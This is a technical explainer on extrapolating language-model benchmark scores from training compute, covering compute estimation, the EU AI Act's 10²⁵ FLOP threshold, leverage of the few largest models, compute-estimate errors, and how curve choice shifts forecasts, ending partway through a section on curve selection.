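# Extrapolating benchmark scores from training compute to the largest AI models: few data points, curve choice and forecast error

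## How benchmark scores are predicted from training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage a model gets right. Language models' scores have risen with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and they have risen regularly enough for researchers to fit a curve. Researchers plot each model's score against its training compute, fit a line or an S-shaped curve through the points, and extend it to estimate what a larger model that nobody has trained yet should score. There are no data beyond the largest existing model, so the forecast needs an interval around it, and much of the difficulty is deciding how wide to make that interval.

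Developers want to know how well a model will perform before they pay to train it, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) cites forecasting the performance of expensive models from cheaper ones as a key motivation for this kind of work. Forecasters use the curves relating compute to scores to estimate when models might reach a given level of ability. Regulators mostly use compute itself as a proxy for capability, without the curves, because a developer can estimate compute before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

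### Training compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it, so 164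 passes through 61 billion tokens give a D of about 10 trillion.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for these models N has to be the number of active parameters.

Developers of many commercial models publish neither N nor D. Training compute then has to be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed 50% utilisation give about 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilisation were 35%, the estimate would fall by 30%, which is the error margin the Commission allows providers who report their own compute. A 30% error in either direction moves a point by only 0.11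 to 0.15 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Outsiders who have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run can be wrong by much more.

A model's recorded training compute also depends on what is counted. The Commission includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples the developer later discarded. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, it excludes the larger model's compute. A distilled model can therefore score far higher than other models with similar recorded compute, for a reason that has little to do with the benchmark.

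In the European Union, a model's legal status depends partly on its training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The presumption remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The amending regulation that entered into force that day postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

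According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that the model lacks the presumed capabilities, which in effect means that it falls well below the curve. The Commission can designate a model that used less compute, and Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

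### Loss, scores and scaled compute

The oldest and most regular of these curves do not predict benchmark scores at all. They predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text: the less probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher its loss. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the usual relationship as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss, the part above the floor, by 10^(−α). With an α of 0.15, chosen here for illustration, a tenfold increase leaves 71% of the excess, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

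Training compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, on which every factor of ten takes up the same width. This is mainly because progress comes from multiplying compute, so equal multiples should be equal steps. It also makes the plot easier to read, since published models span many orders of magnitude and all but the largest few would be bunched at the left edge of an ordinary axis.

Unlike loss, a benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it seldom falls much below the score from random guessing. Between these limits, a model may get steadily better at predicting text for a long time before it answers more questions correctly. An accurate loss forecast therefore does not guarantee an accurate score forecast, because converting loss to a score adds its own error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarizes earlier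 work as showing that more compute has brought smooth and predictable improvements in loss and, to a lesser extent, in performance on practical tasks. Researchers usually fit bounded scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for pass rates during reinforcement learning and contrasts the sigmoid with the power law customary for pre-training.

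Loss is still useful as an intermediate step in predicting a score, because it gives a common scale for comparing models built differently. Two models can have the same compute but very different mixes of size and data. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. It took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, which had fewer than 900 tokens per parameter. The smaller model therefore appears further to the right on a plot of raw compute, although much of its compute went to training on extra text that it had little capacity to learn from.

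Scaled compute corrects for how well a developer split training compute between model size (N) and training data (D). *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes the method. It was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch first uses a scaling law to estimate a model's loss from N and D, then calculates how much compute would reach that loss with the best possible split. This amount is the model's scaled compute.

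A simplified example shows roughly how large the correction is. Suppose the excess loss is the sum of a term for model size N, A/N^0.3, and a term for the amount of training data D, B/D^0.3. For a given amount of compute C, the best split between size and data makes the two terms equal. Training a model ten times smaller than the best size on ten times the data uses the same compute, but doubles the first term (10^0.3 ≈ 2) and halves the second, so the excess loss rises by about 25%. Under the best split, the excess loss falls only as C^(−0.15), so a model trained that way with 23% of the compute would have done equally well. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore be plotted at 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

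The correction is only as accurate as the scaling law behind it. Epoch estimates each model's loss from its parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), so two models with the same N and D get the same scaled compute even if one was trained on much cleaner data. Any advantage from the cleaner data then shows up as scatter around the curve.

### The fitting procedure

The analyst first collects models that have a score on the same benchmark, preferably under the same test conditions, since a change in the wording of the prompts can shift a score by itself. The analyst then takes the logarithm of each model's training compute, raw or scaled, and chooses a curve to fit. Straight lines and sigmoids are both common, and the choice strongly affects predictions beyond the range of the data. Epoch used simple curves with few parameters because it typically had only tens of data points per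 task.

Fitting a curve means adjusting its parameters until it passes as close to the points as possible. The residual is a model's actual score minus the score the curve gives it. If the curve gives 70% and the model scores 74%, the residual is plus 4 points. The most common method picks the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. A point at the far end of the compute range can shift the curve towards itself much more than one in the crowded middle, a property statisticians call leverage.

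After fitting the curve, the analyst uses it to predict a model's score from its training compute. If that compute lies within the range of the data, the prediction is an interpolation, constrained by known models on both sides. If it exceeds the compute of the largest model in the data, the prediction is an extrapolation and assumes that the curve keeps its shape. The next larger model will usually also be trained with newer methods, so the curve has to hold for a new generation of models too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* addresses this by fitting curves to earlier generations of models and checking them on later ones.

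The last step is to attach an interval to the forecast. In its 2023 forecast for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Epoch estimated that if trends held, models could pass 80%, which it took as human-level performance, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. It put the chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the central estimate, at about 90%.

### What the interval covers, and how to check it

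A confidence interval is a range for the curve itself, which gives the average score of models at a given compute. A prediction interval is a range for the score of one new model, so forecasts for the next larger model need this kind. It is wider because it also allows for the scatter of single models around the average. Suppose the curve's height is uncertain by 3 points (one standard deviation) and single models scatter around it by 5. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% confidence interval is about ±5 points and the 90% prediction interval about ±10. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to zero, but the prediction interval will never fall much below ±8, because more data doesn't reduce the scatter of single models.

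Published charts do not always show the full uncertainty of a forecast. Zhao and Ren illustrate extrapolation with simulated training runs and a 90% band that widens with distance from the data. The band is a confidence interval for the mean, and it takes both the loss floor and the power-law form as given. Zhao and Ren state these conditions and add that estimating the floor would increase the uncertainty. A reader who took the band as the range for a single future run would still expect too much precision.

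A back-test checks a forecasting method against known results. The analyst fits the curve without the largest models, predicts their scores, and compares the predictions with the actual scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* repeats this with different cut-offs and reports how the error varies with the ratio between the target model's compute and the largest compute in the fit. This is more informative than a single average error because predicting scores for a model twice as large is much easier than for one a hundred times as large.

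Back-tests can also check the prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be 90%. A handful of withheld models gives only a rough estimate of coverage. If a method's intervals have a true coverage of only 70%, there is still about a 15% chance that they will contain nine or ten out of ten independent outcomes and appear accurate.

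### Controlled series and published collections

The models used to fit a curve can come from a controlled series, in which one team trains models of different sizes with the same architecture, training method and sort of data. Their scores tend to lie close to a smooth curve because the models differ in little apart from scale. But such series are short. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that researchers often fit standard compute curves to only three to five models of one family, and that the resulting predictions hold only for that family's way of scaling. A curve with three free parameters can usually pass exactly through three points, which leaves no residuals for estimating the scatter, and five points give little more information about it.

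The alternative is to pool published models from many developers. Epoch's 2023 dataset had 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Such a dataset can show how much models with similar compute differ in practice, but it mixes the effect of scale with the effects of other differences between developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* attributes part of this variation to efficiency, with some model families getting more capability from the same compute than others.

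The better data source depends on whose model is being forecast. A developer scaling up its own recipe can reasonably start from its own series of models, as long as the recipe stays the same. An outsider forecasting the next frontier model from any company has to allow for differences between model families, so the forecast interval should be wider. Pooling families also adds little data at the sparse upper end of the compute range. If Epoch's 36 model sizes were spread evenly, there would be about seven for each factor of ten in compute, several of them from the same family.

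## How much a few very large models determine the fitted curve

A forecast for the next larger model depends mostly on the upper end of the compute range, where there are very few models. For a straight line, an exact formula gives how much each model influences the fit, using only the models' compute. The formula is also useful for benchmark scores, because researchers often convert them to logits, an unbounded scale on which a sigmoid becomes a straight line.

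### Leverage in a straight-line fit

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute and x̄ the average of x over all n models. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the model's leverage is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx

where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of all n models from x̄. Leverage is the amount by which the fitted line at the model's own position moves when its score moves by one unit.

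The 1/n term in a model's leverage is its share in setting the line's overall height, and it is the same for every model. The other term, (x − x̄)²/Sxx, comes from the slope. Raising one model's score by one unit changes the slope by (x − x̄)/Sxx, so models farther from x̄ tilt the line more. The tilt moves the line at the model's own position by the slope change times x − x̄, which is why the distance is squared. Dividing by Sxx scales the squared distance by the spread of the whole dataset. The leverages add up to 2, one for each parameter of the line, so the average is 2/n.

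For ten models with log compute of 22, 22, 22.5, 22.5, 23, 23, 23.5, 23.5, 24 and 26, the mean is 23.2 and the sum of squared deviations from it (Sxx) is 12.6. In a straight-line fit, the largest model's leverage is 0.1 + 2.8²/12.6 = 0.72, compared with an average of 0.2 across the ten models.

A forecast at another compute value x₀ is also a weighted sum of the ten scores, in which each score has weight 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(x − x̄)/Sxx. These are the leverages, and the weights for a forecast at 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest model's compute:

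| Log₁₀ compute | Models | Leverage of each | Weight of each in the forecast at 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 0.21 | −0.26 |
| 22.5 | 2 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 23 | 2 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| 23.5 | 2 | 0.11 | +0.19 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.15 | +0.34 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.72 | +0.94 |

If the largest model scores one logit above its expected value, the forecast rises by 0.94 logits, for example from 70% to 86%. The same deviation in a model at 10²³ FLOP would raise the forecast by less than one percentage point. The smallest models have negative weights because raising their scores makes the line flatter.

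Leaving out the top model reduces Sxx from 12.6 to 3.9. The slope's standard error is the scatter divided by √Sxx, so it becomes 1.8 times larger for the same scatter. The forecast at 10²⁷ would also be three orders of magnitude beyond the data instead of one. If the top model is typical for its compute, it is the most informative point in the dataset, but no other model is close enough in compute to show whether it is typical.

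### Why the residual can look harmless

Checking residuals, a common way to find unusual models, works badly for the model with the most leverage. If the top model scores one logit too high, the fitted line rises there by 0.72 logits, leaving a residual of only 0.28. If single models normally scatter by half a logit, that residual does not stand out.

Dividing a residual by 1 − h gives the error the line would have made if the analyst had fitted it without that model. For the top model this is 0.28/0.28, which recovers the full logit. Cook's distance, a standard measure of influence, combines the two quantities:

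D = e² × h / (2s² × (1 − h)²)

Here e is the residual, s is the typical scatter, and 2 is the number of parameters in the line. If s is half a logit, the top model's D is about 1.4, above the value of 1 that many analysts treat as a warning. A model at 10²³ FLOP whose score is also one logit away from the line fitted without it has a much larger residual, 0.90, but its D is only 0.2.

A second model at 10²⁶ FLOP would help more than any diagnostic. With two models, each would have a leverage of 0.42, and a one-logit deviation in either score would move the forecast by 0.55 logits instead of 0.94. The difference between their scores would also give a first indication of how much scores vary among models of that size.

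### Fewer independent points than models

The leverage formula treats every model as separate evidence. Models of one family share training data and methods, so when one of them scores above the curve the others probably will too. For n models in groups of m, a common approximation for the effective number of points is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between residuals in the same group. The formula applies to the average score and, when all models in a group have the same compute, to the slope as well.

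Fine-tuned variants of one base model are close to that case. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) assembled a dataset of 809 models, one of the largest of this kind. Of these, 770 come from a public leaderboard and derive from 211 base models, about 3.6 variants each. When a variant had no token count of its own, the researchers used its base model's. With a ρ of 0.5, the 770 models carry about as much information as 330 independent ones, and with a ρ of 1, only as much as 211.

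When the models in a family differ in compute, an advantage they share can change the slope of the fitted line. The change is small if the family has models throughout the range. But suppose the models at 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP in the example come from one developer whose methods add half a logit. The fit can't separate the effect of those methods from the effect of compute, so the forecast at 10²⁷ FLOP rises by 0.64 logits. That forecast may be right for the same developer's next model, but it is too high for other developers' models.

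Some methods also deliberately discard most of the models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted their compute trends only to those of their 38 models that no model with less compute had outscored. How many models remain depends on how closely scores follow compute. If the two were unrelated, about four of the 38 would remain on average, and if every increase in compute brought a higher score, all 38 would remain.

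This selection also removes large models that underperform. In the ten-model example, a top model that scored below the one at 10²⁴ would drop out of the fit, while one that scored a logit too high would stay in and have even more leverage than before. Pimpale and colleagues want to forecast the best performance available at a given time, so the selection makes sense for them. But if the same fit is used to forecast the result of one planned training run, the forecast will tend to be too optimistic.

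*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses a less drastic version of the same approach. It fits a high quantile of the scores of about 7,000 model checkpoints, so only a small share of them lies above the curve. The fit uses all the checkpoints, but a few strong models still determine the curve's height at the upper end of the compute range.

### Errors in the compute figures

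Everything so far assumes that the compute value x is correct, but for many large models it is only a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way for estimates graded "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". On the compute axis, these are errors of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Random errors in the compute values make the fitted line too flat. If V is the variance of the models' true log compute and E is the variance of the errors, the fitted slope is on average about V/(V + E) times the true one. In the ten-model example, V is 1.26. Independent errors of the "confident" kind in every model would reduce the slope by about 7%, and errors of the "likely" kind would reduce it by about 23%.

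An error in recording the compute of just the top model can distort the fit almost as much. Suppose the model's score is exactly typical for 10²⁶ FLOP, but the analyst records its compute as 10²⁷. The fitted slope is then 19% too low, and the model's leverage rises from 0.72 to 0.82 because it appears further from the rest. If the true slope is 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, as Mertens and colleagues estimate, the forecast for 10²⁷ is about 0.65 logits too low.

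Some published compute figures are unsuitable for fitting scores against compute because they were themselves inferred from benchmark scores. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes fits sigmoids to models with known compute and uses them to estimate how much compute would explain the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch tested the method on withheld models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. That accuracy may be good enough for deciding whether a model probably passed a legal threshold. But in a plot of scores against compute, such a model lies close to the curve because Epoch used a curve to estimate its compute, so it adds no evidence and makes the scatter look smaller than it is. Epoch's documentation tells users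 to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks depend on compute.

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what to count as training compute. Developers apply it after pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. At that ratio, leaving out the later phase moves a model's point on the compute axis by 0.004 of an order of magnitude. If the two phases become equally large, leaving one out moves the point by 0.3. Pimpale and colleagues count only pre-training compute.

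The training methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, affect scores more than they affect total compute. Epoch estimates, from limited data, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. It concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on many useful tasks. On a plot of score against total training compute, GPT-5 would therefore appear to the left of GPT-4.5 and, on those tasks, above it. A curve through both would slope downwards at the high-compute end, even if the compute figures were exact, because the two models divided their compute differently between pre-training and post-training.

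### How many large models are usable

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 25 of them have a numerical estimate. Epoch appears to have derived seven of these estimates from benchmark scores alone. Several of the other 18 are based on reported costs, hardware rumours or comparisons with other models. Epoch grades nine estimates as high-precision, including one for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time.

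That leaves at most eight finished models above 10²⁵ FLOP with a reliable figure, and fewer on any benchmark that lacks scores for some of them. Seven lie between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, twelve times the next largest. In a straight-line fit to these eight, Grok 3 would have a leverage of 0.86, more than the top model in the invented example. Adding smaller models would lower its leverage, but Grok 3 would still be the only reliable point above 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 is the only other model in the table with an estimate above 10²⁶, and Epoch labels that estimate, 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative.

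Data points near the top of the compute range are scarce partly because the top moves up with the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that, historically, a median of three notable models per year came within a factor of ten of the largest run. By contrast, the number of models above any fixed threshold rises quickly as runs grow. Epoch's median projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

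The shortage has since worsened because developers disclose less. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audits 62 selected AI systems with evidence up to 12 August 2026. It has no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the model itself), including every closed model in the selection from 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose compute is often easier to calculate, has a METR horizon.

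Epoch AI's research overview, which includes survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The newest frontier models may therefore lie beyond the last point on the curve, with published scores but no published compute. Commentators have guessed at the compute of some of them, but adding a guess at the far right of the plot gives the least certain figure the highest leverage on the fit.

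### Compute and efficiency across 809 models

Mertens and colleagues put a number on how much of the progress in scores comes from compute. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025 and have scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The researchers corrected the scores for guessing, converted them to logits and estimated the regression

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

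The data is divided into three periods, and the period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The rest is specific to the model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The standard error is 0.19, clustered by developer to allow for some of the dependence between related models. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, the model-specific residual for 47%, and developer and period effects for the rest.

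Dividing an effect by β gives the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent compute multiplier. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a model from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match one from the last. Differences between developers can be larger than this. Microsoft's models score as if they had about 60 times the compute of comparable models from small developers, and DeepSeek's score as if they had 2.3 times as much.

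The model-specific differences matter most for a forecast. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after the regression accounts for developer and period. This gap is 1.27 logits, so if the middle of the range is a score of 50%, the two models score about 65% and 35%. If the largest models vary as much as the rest, a forecast based on the next model's compute, developer and release date would still be uncertain by roughly that much.

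The slope is also less certain for the largest models than the overall figure implies. Among models from major developers, β is 0.47 for the 61 with above-median compute and 1.10 for the 61 below the median. A tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 70% to a predicted 84% with the overall slope, but to 79% with the slope for large models.

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The regression was fitted to 809 models, but this result comes from applying it to only two, the top scorers of the first and last periods: Meta's Llama 2 70B at 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 84.6%. Their scores differ by 2.5 logits. Their recorded compute differs by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. At 0.79 logits per order of magnitude, compute accounts for 2.9 logits, more than the whole rise. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference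 between the developers adds 0.3, while the difference between the two model-specific effects subtracts 1.3, which brings the sum to roughly the observed total.

The training compute used for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (4 × 10²⁷) FLOP, is a third-party estimate. Mertens and colleagues took it from a public table of models because no official figure exists, and they say such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that peak. The low ends of these three ranges give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high ends give about 7 × 10²⁶. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the figure in the regression.

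The next table shows how much of the 2.5-logit rise compute explains under these different assumptions.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | With the overall slope (0.79) | With the slope for large models (0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 logits (115%) | 1.7 logits (68%) |
| 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP (high hardware estimate) | 2.3 logits (92%) | 1.4 logits (54%) |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (low hardware estimate) | 1.6 logits (64%) | 1.0 logits (38%) |

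These figures are only a sensitivity check, because lowering GPT-4.5's compute would also change the regression, probably making the slope for large models steeper. Even so, the share attributed to compute depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. That estimate also affects the paper's finding that GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's, since an overestimate would lower GPT-4.5's model effect.

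Despite the large sample, the estimate for GPT-4.5 also depends heavily on a few models. The paper's rules for choosing its main developers imply that OpenAI has at most three models in the data. When a developer effect is estimated from three models, each has a leverage of at least a third, however many other models are in the regression. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so there is little evidence that its efficiency differs from that of a small developer.

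As a check, Mertens and colleagues removed the 16 proprietary models with third-party estimates, and they report that compute remained the main driver of frontier progress. Without those models, the top scorer is DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 logits. The scores imply a total rise of 1.8 logits, but the paper's table gives 2.5 and its components add up to 1.2.

DeepSeek V3's compute figure also looks too high. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives the paper's value of 10^25.8 FLOP, but Epoch's documentation recommends counting only the active ones, which gives 10^24.5 FLOP. With the lower figure, compute would explain about 0.5 logits of the 1.8-logit rise, and most of the rise would come from better methods.

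## Straight line, logit or sigmoid: how the choice of curve changes the forecast

Even with exact compute figures and plenty of large models, the forecast still depends on which kind of curve the analyst fits.

### The common curve families

Let S be the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C the training compute and x the base-10 logarithm of C. The simplest curve is a straight line in log compute:

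S = a + b × x

A straight line has two parameters and assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line isn't capped at 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range of compute.

A line in the logit of the score also has two parameters:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = a + b × x

A straight line fitted to the logit of the score S assumes that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer, S/(1 − S), by the same factor. Plotted as scores against the logarithm of compute, the line becomes a sigmoid with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. The sigmoid is steepest at 50% and symmetrical around that point, so going from 50% to 90% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 10% to 50%.

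A sigmoid with a free ceiling adds a third parameter, A, for the highest score that any amount of compute would reach:

S = A / (1 + e^(−(a + b × x)))

With a ceiling of A, the curve is steepest where the score is half of A. This ceiling is hard to estimate until scores start to level off. Some versions also add a floor. The "floored sigmoid law" in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps accuracy flat up to an emergence point, after which it follows a sigmoid.

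Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a power law in transformed accuracy:

−ln S = K / C^α

This formula has two parameters, K and α, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln S by the same factor. When scores are close to 100%, −ln S is almost equal to the error rate, so under the formula each tenfold increase removes about the same share of the remaining errors. Plotted against log compute, the curve is a lopsided S that is steepest at a score of 37% and rises more gradually above that point than below it. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

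They rejected a plain power law in the score itself because it bends only one way, while scores on some of their benchmarks accelerate at low compute and flatten later. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) raises the same objection to simple power laws, since many scaling curves are nearly flat at first.

A "broken" power law can change its slope. With one break, the formula is

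S = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

A broken neural scaling law with one break has six parameters. The score normally approaches a as compute grows, and b sets the size of the remaining gap. The power law's exponent is c₀ well below the break and c₀ + c₁ well above it, d is the compute at which the break occurs, and f determines how gradual the break is. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced the form and allows any number of breaks. Each break adds three parameters, so a curve with k breaks has 3 + 3k, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). More breaks let the curve fit the data more flexibly, but extrapolating it still assumes that no further break follows the last one visible in the data.

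### One pair of scores, four forecasts

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 30% and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 45%. Two points determine a two-parameter curve exactly. A sigmoid with a free ceiling has a third parameter, so the analyst has to choose the ceiling, here 70%. All four curves in the table pass through both points.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Line in log compute | Line in logit score | Power law in −ln S | Sigmoid with 70% ceiling |
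|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 60% | 61% | 59% | 57% |
| 10²⁷ | 75% | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| 10²⁸ | 90% | 85% | 79% | 67% |
| 10²⁹ | 105% | 92% | 86% | 69% |

The forecasts are within 4 points of each other one order of magnitude beyond the data. The gap grows to 11 points at two orders and 23 at three, and by 10²⁹ FLOP the straight line gives a score above 100%. The logit line is slightly above the straight line at first, because a sigmoid is steepest around 50%, but later falls below it.

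The logit line and the power law both have a ceiling of 100%, but they are 6 points apart at 10²⁸ because they approach it at different rates. Near the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 52% of the errors under the logit line and 66% under the power law.

In this example, the choice of curve affects a forecast one order of magnitude out less than the scatter of single models, which can easily be 10 points either way. This is only because the scores are in the middle of the range. If the two models had scored 70% and 85%, the forecasts at 10²⁶ would be 100% for the straight line, 93% for the logit line and the power law, and 89% for a sigmoid with a 90% ceiling.

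A third model between the first two would hardly help to choose between the curves. At 10^24.5 FLOP, all four curves predict scores between 37.2% and 37.6%. That spread is much smaller than the standard error of a score near 37% on a 1,000-question test, which is about 1.5 points from the limited number of questions alone. With three orders of magnitude more compute, the curves differ by 23 points.

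### Weighting by the scale of measurement

With more than two models, no simple curve passes through all the points, so the analyst has to decide how to measure the errors. A sigmoid with its ceiling at 100% can be fitted by minimizing squared residuals in percentage points or in logits. The two fits use the same formula but weight the models differently.

A small change in a score S changes its logit by 1/(S × (1 − S)) times as much. This factor is 4 at a score of 50% and 21 at 95% or 5%. Once the errors are squared, a one-point miss on a model scoring 95% counts about 28 times as much as one on a model scoring 50% in the logit fit, but the same in the fit to raw scores.

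Adding a model at 10²³ FLOP with a score of 5% to the worked example shows the effect on the forecast:

| | Score | Logit fit | Raw-score fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| Forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP | | 80% | 71% |
| Forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP | | 94% | 87% |

The logit fit comes within about a point of the smallest model's score and overshoots the largest model's by 6 points. The raw-score fit misses the smallest model's score by almost 6 points and the largest model's by 2. Their forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP are 9 points apart, more than twice the spread between the four curve families above.

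The better weighting depends on the source of the scatter. If models scatter around the curve by about the same number of logits at every level of ability, an unweighted logit fit is appropriate. If most of the scatter comes from the limited number of questions, that fit gives too much weight to very high and very low scores. On a 200-question test, the sampling error is about 0.14 logits at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each model in proportion to S × (1 − S). Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so the analyst must drop or adjust them before fitting.

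Krajewski and colleagues first fitted their power law by least squares, then refitted it with a ceiling estimated from the data and a loss function that limits the influence of outliers. On seven of the twelve benchmarks, the ceiling stayed at 100%, so the formula was unchanged. Even so, the average error on held-out runs fell from 1.5 to 0.7 points on LBPP, a programming test, and rose from 5.6 to 6.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The change in fitting method is the most likely reason.

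### Choosing a curve with few points

Choosing the curve with the smallest residuals favours flexible curves, because extra parameters also fit noise. With ten models, replacing a two-parameter curve with a six-parameter one would on average halve the sum of squared residuals, even if the extra parameters described nothing real.

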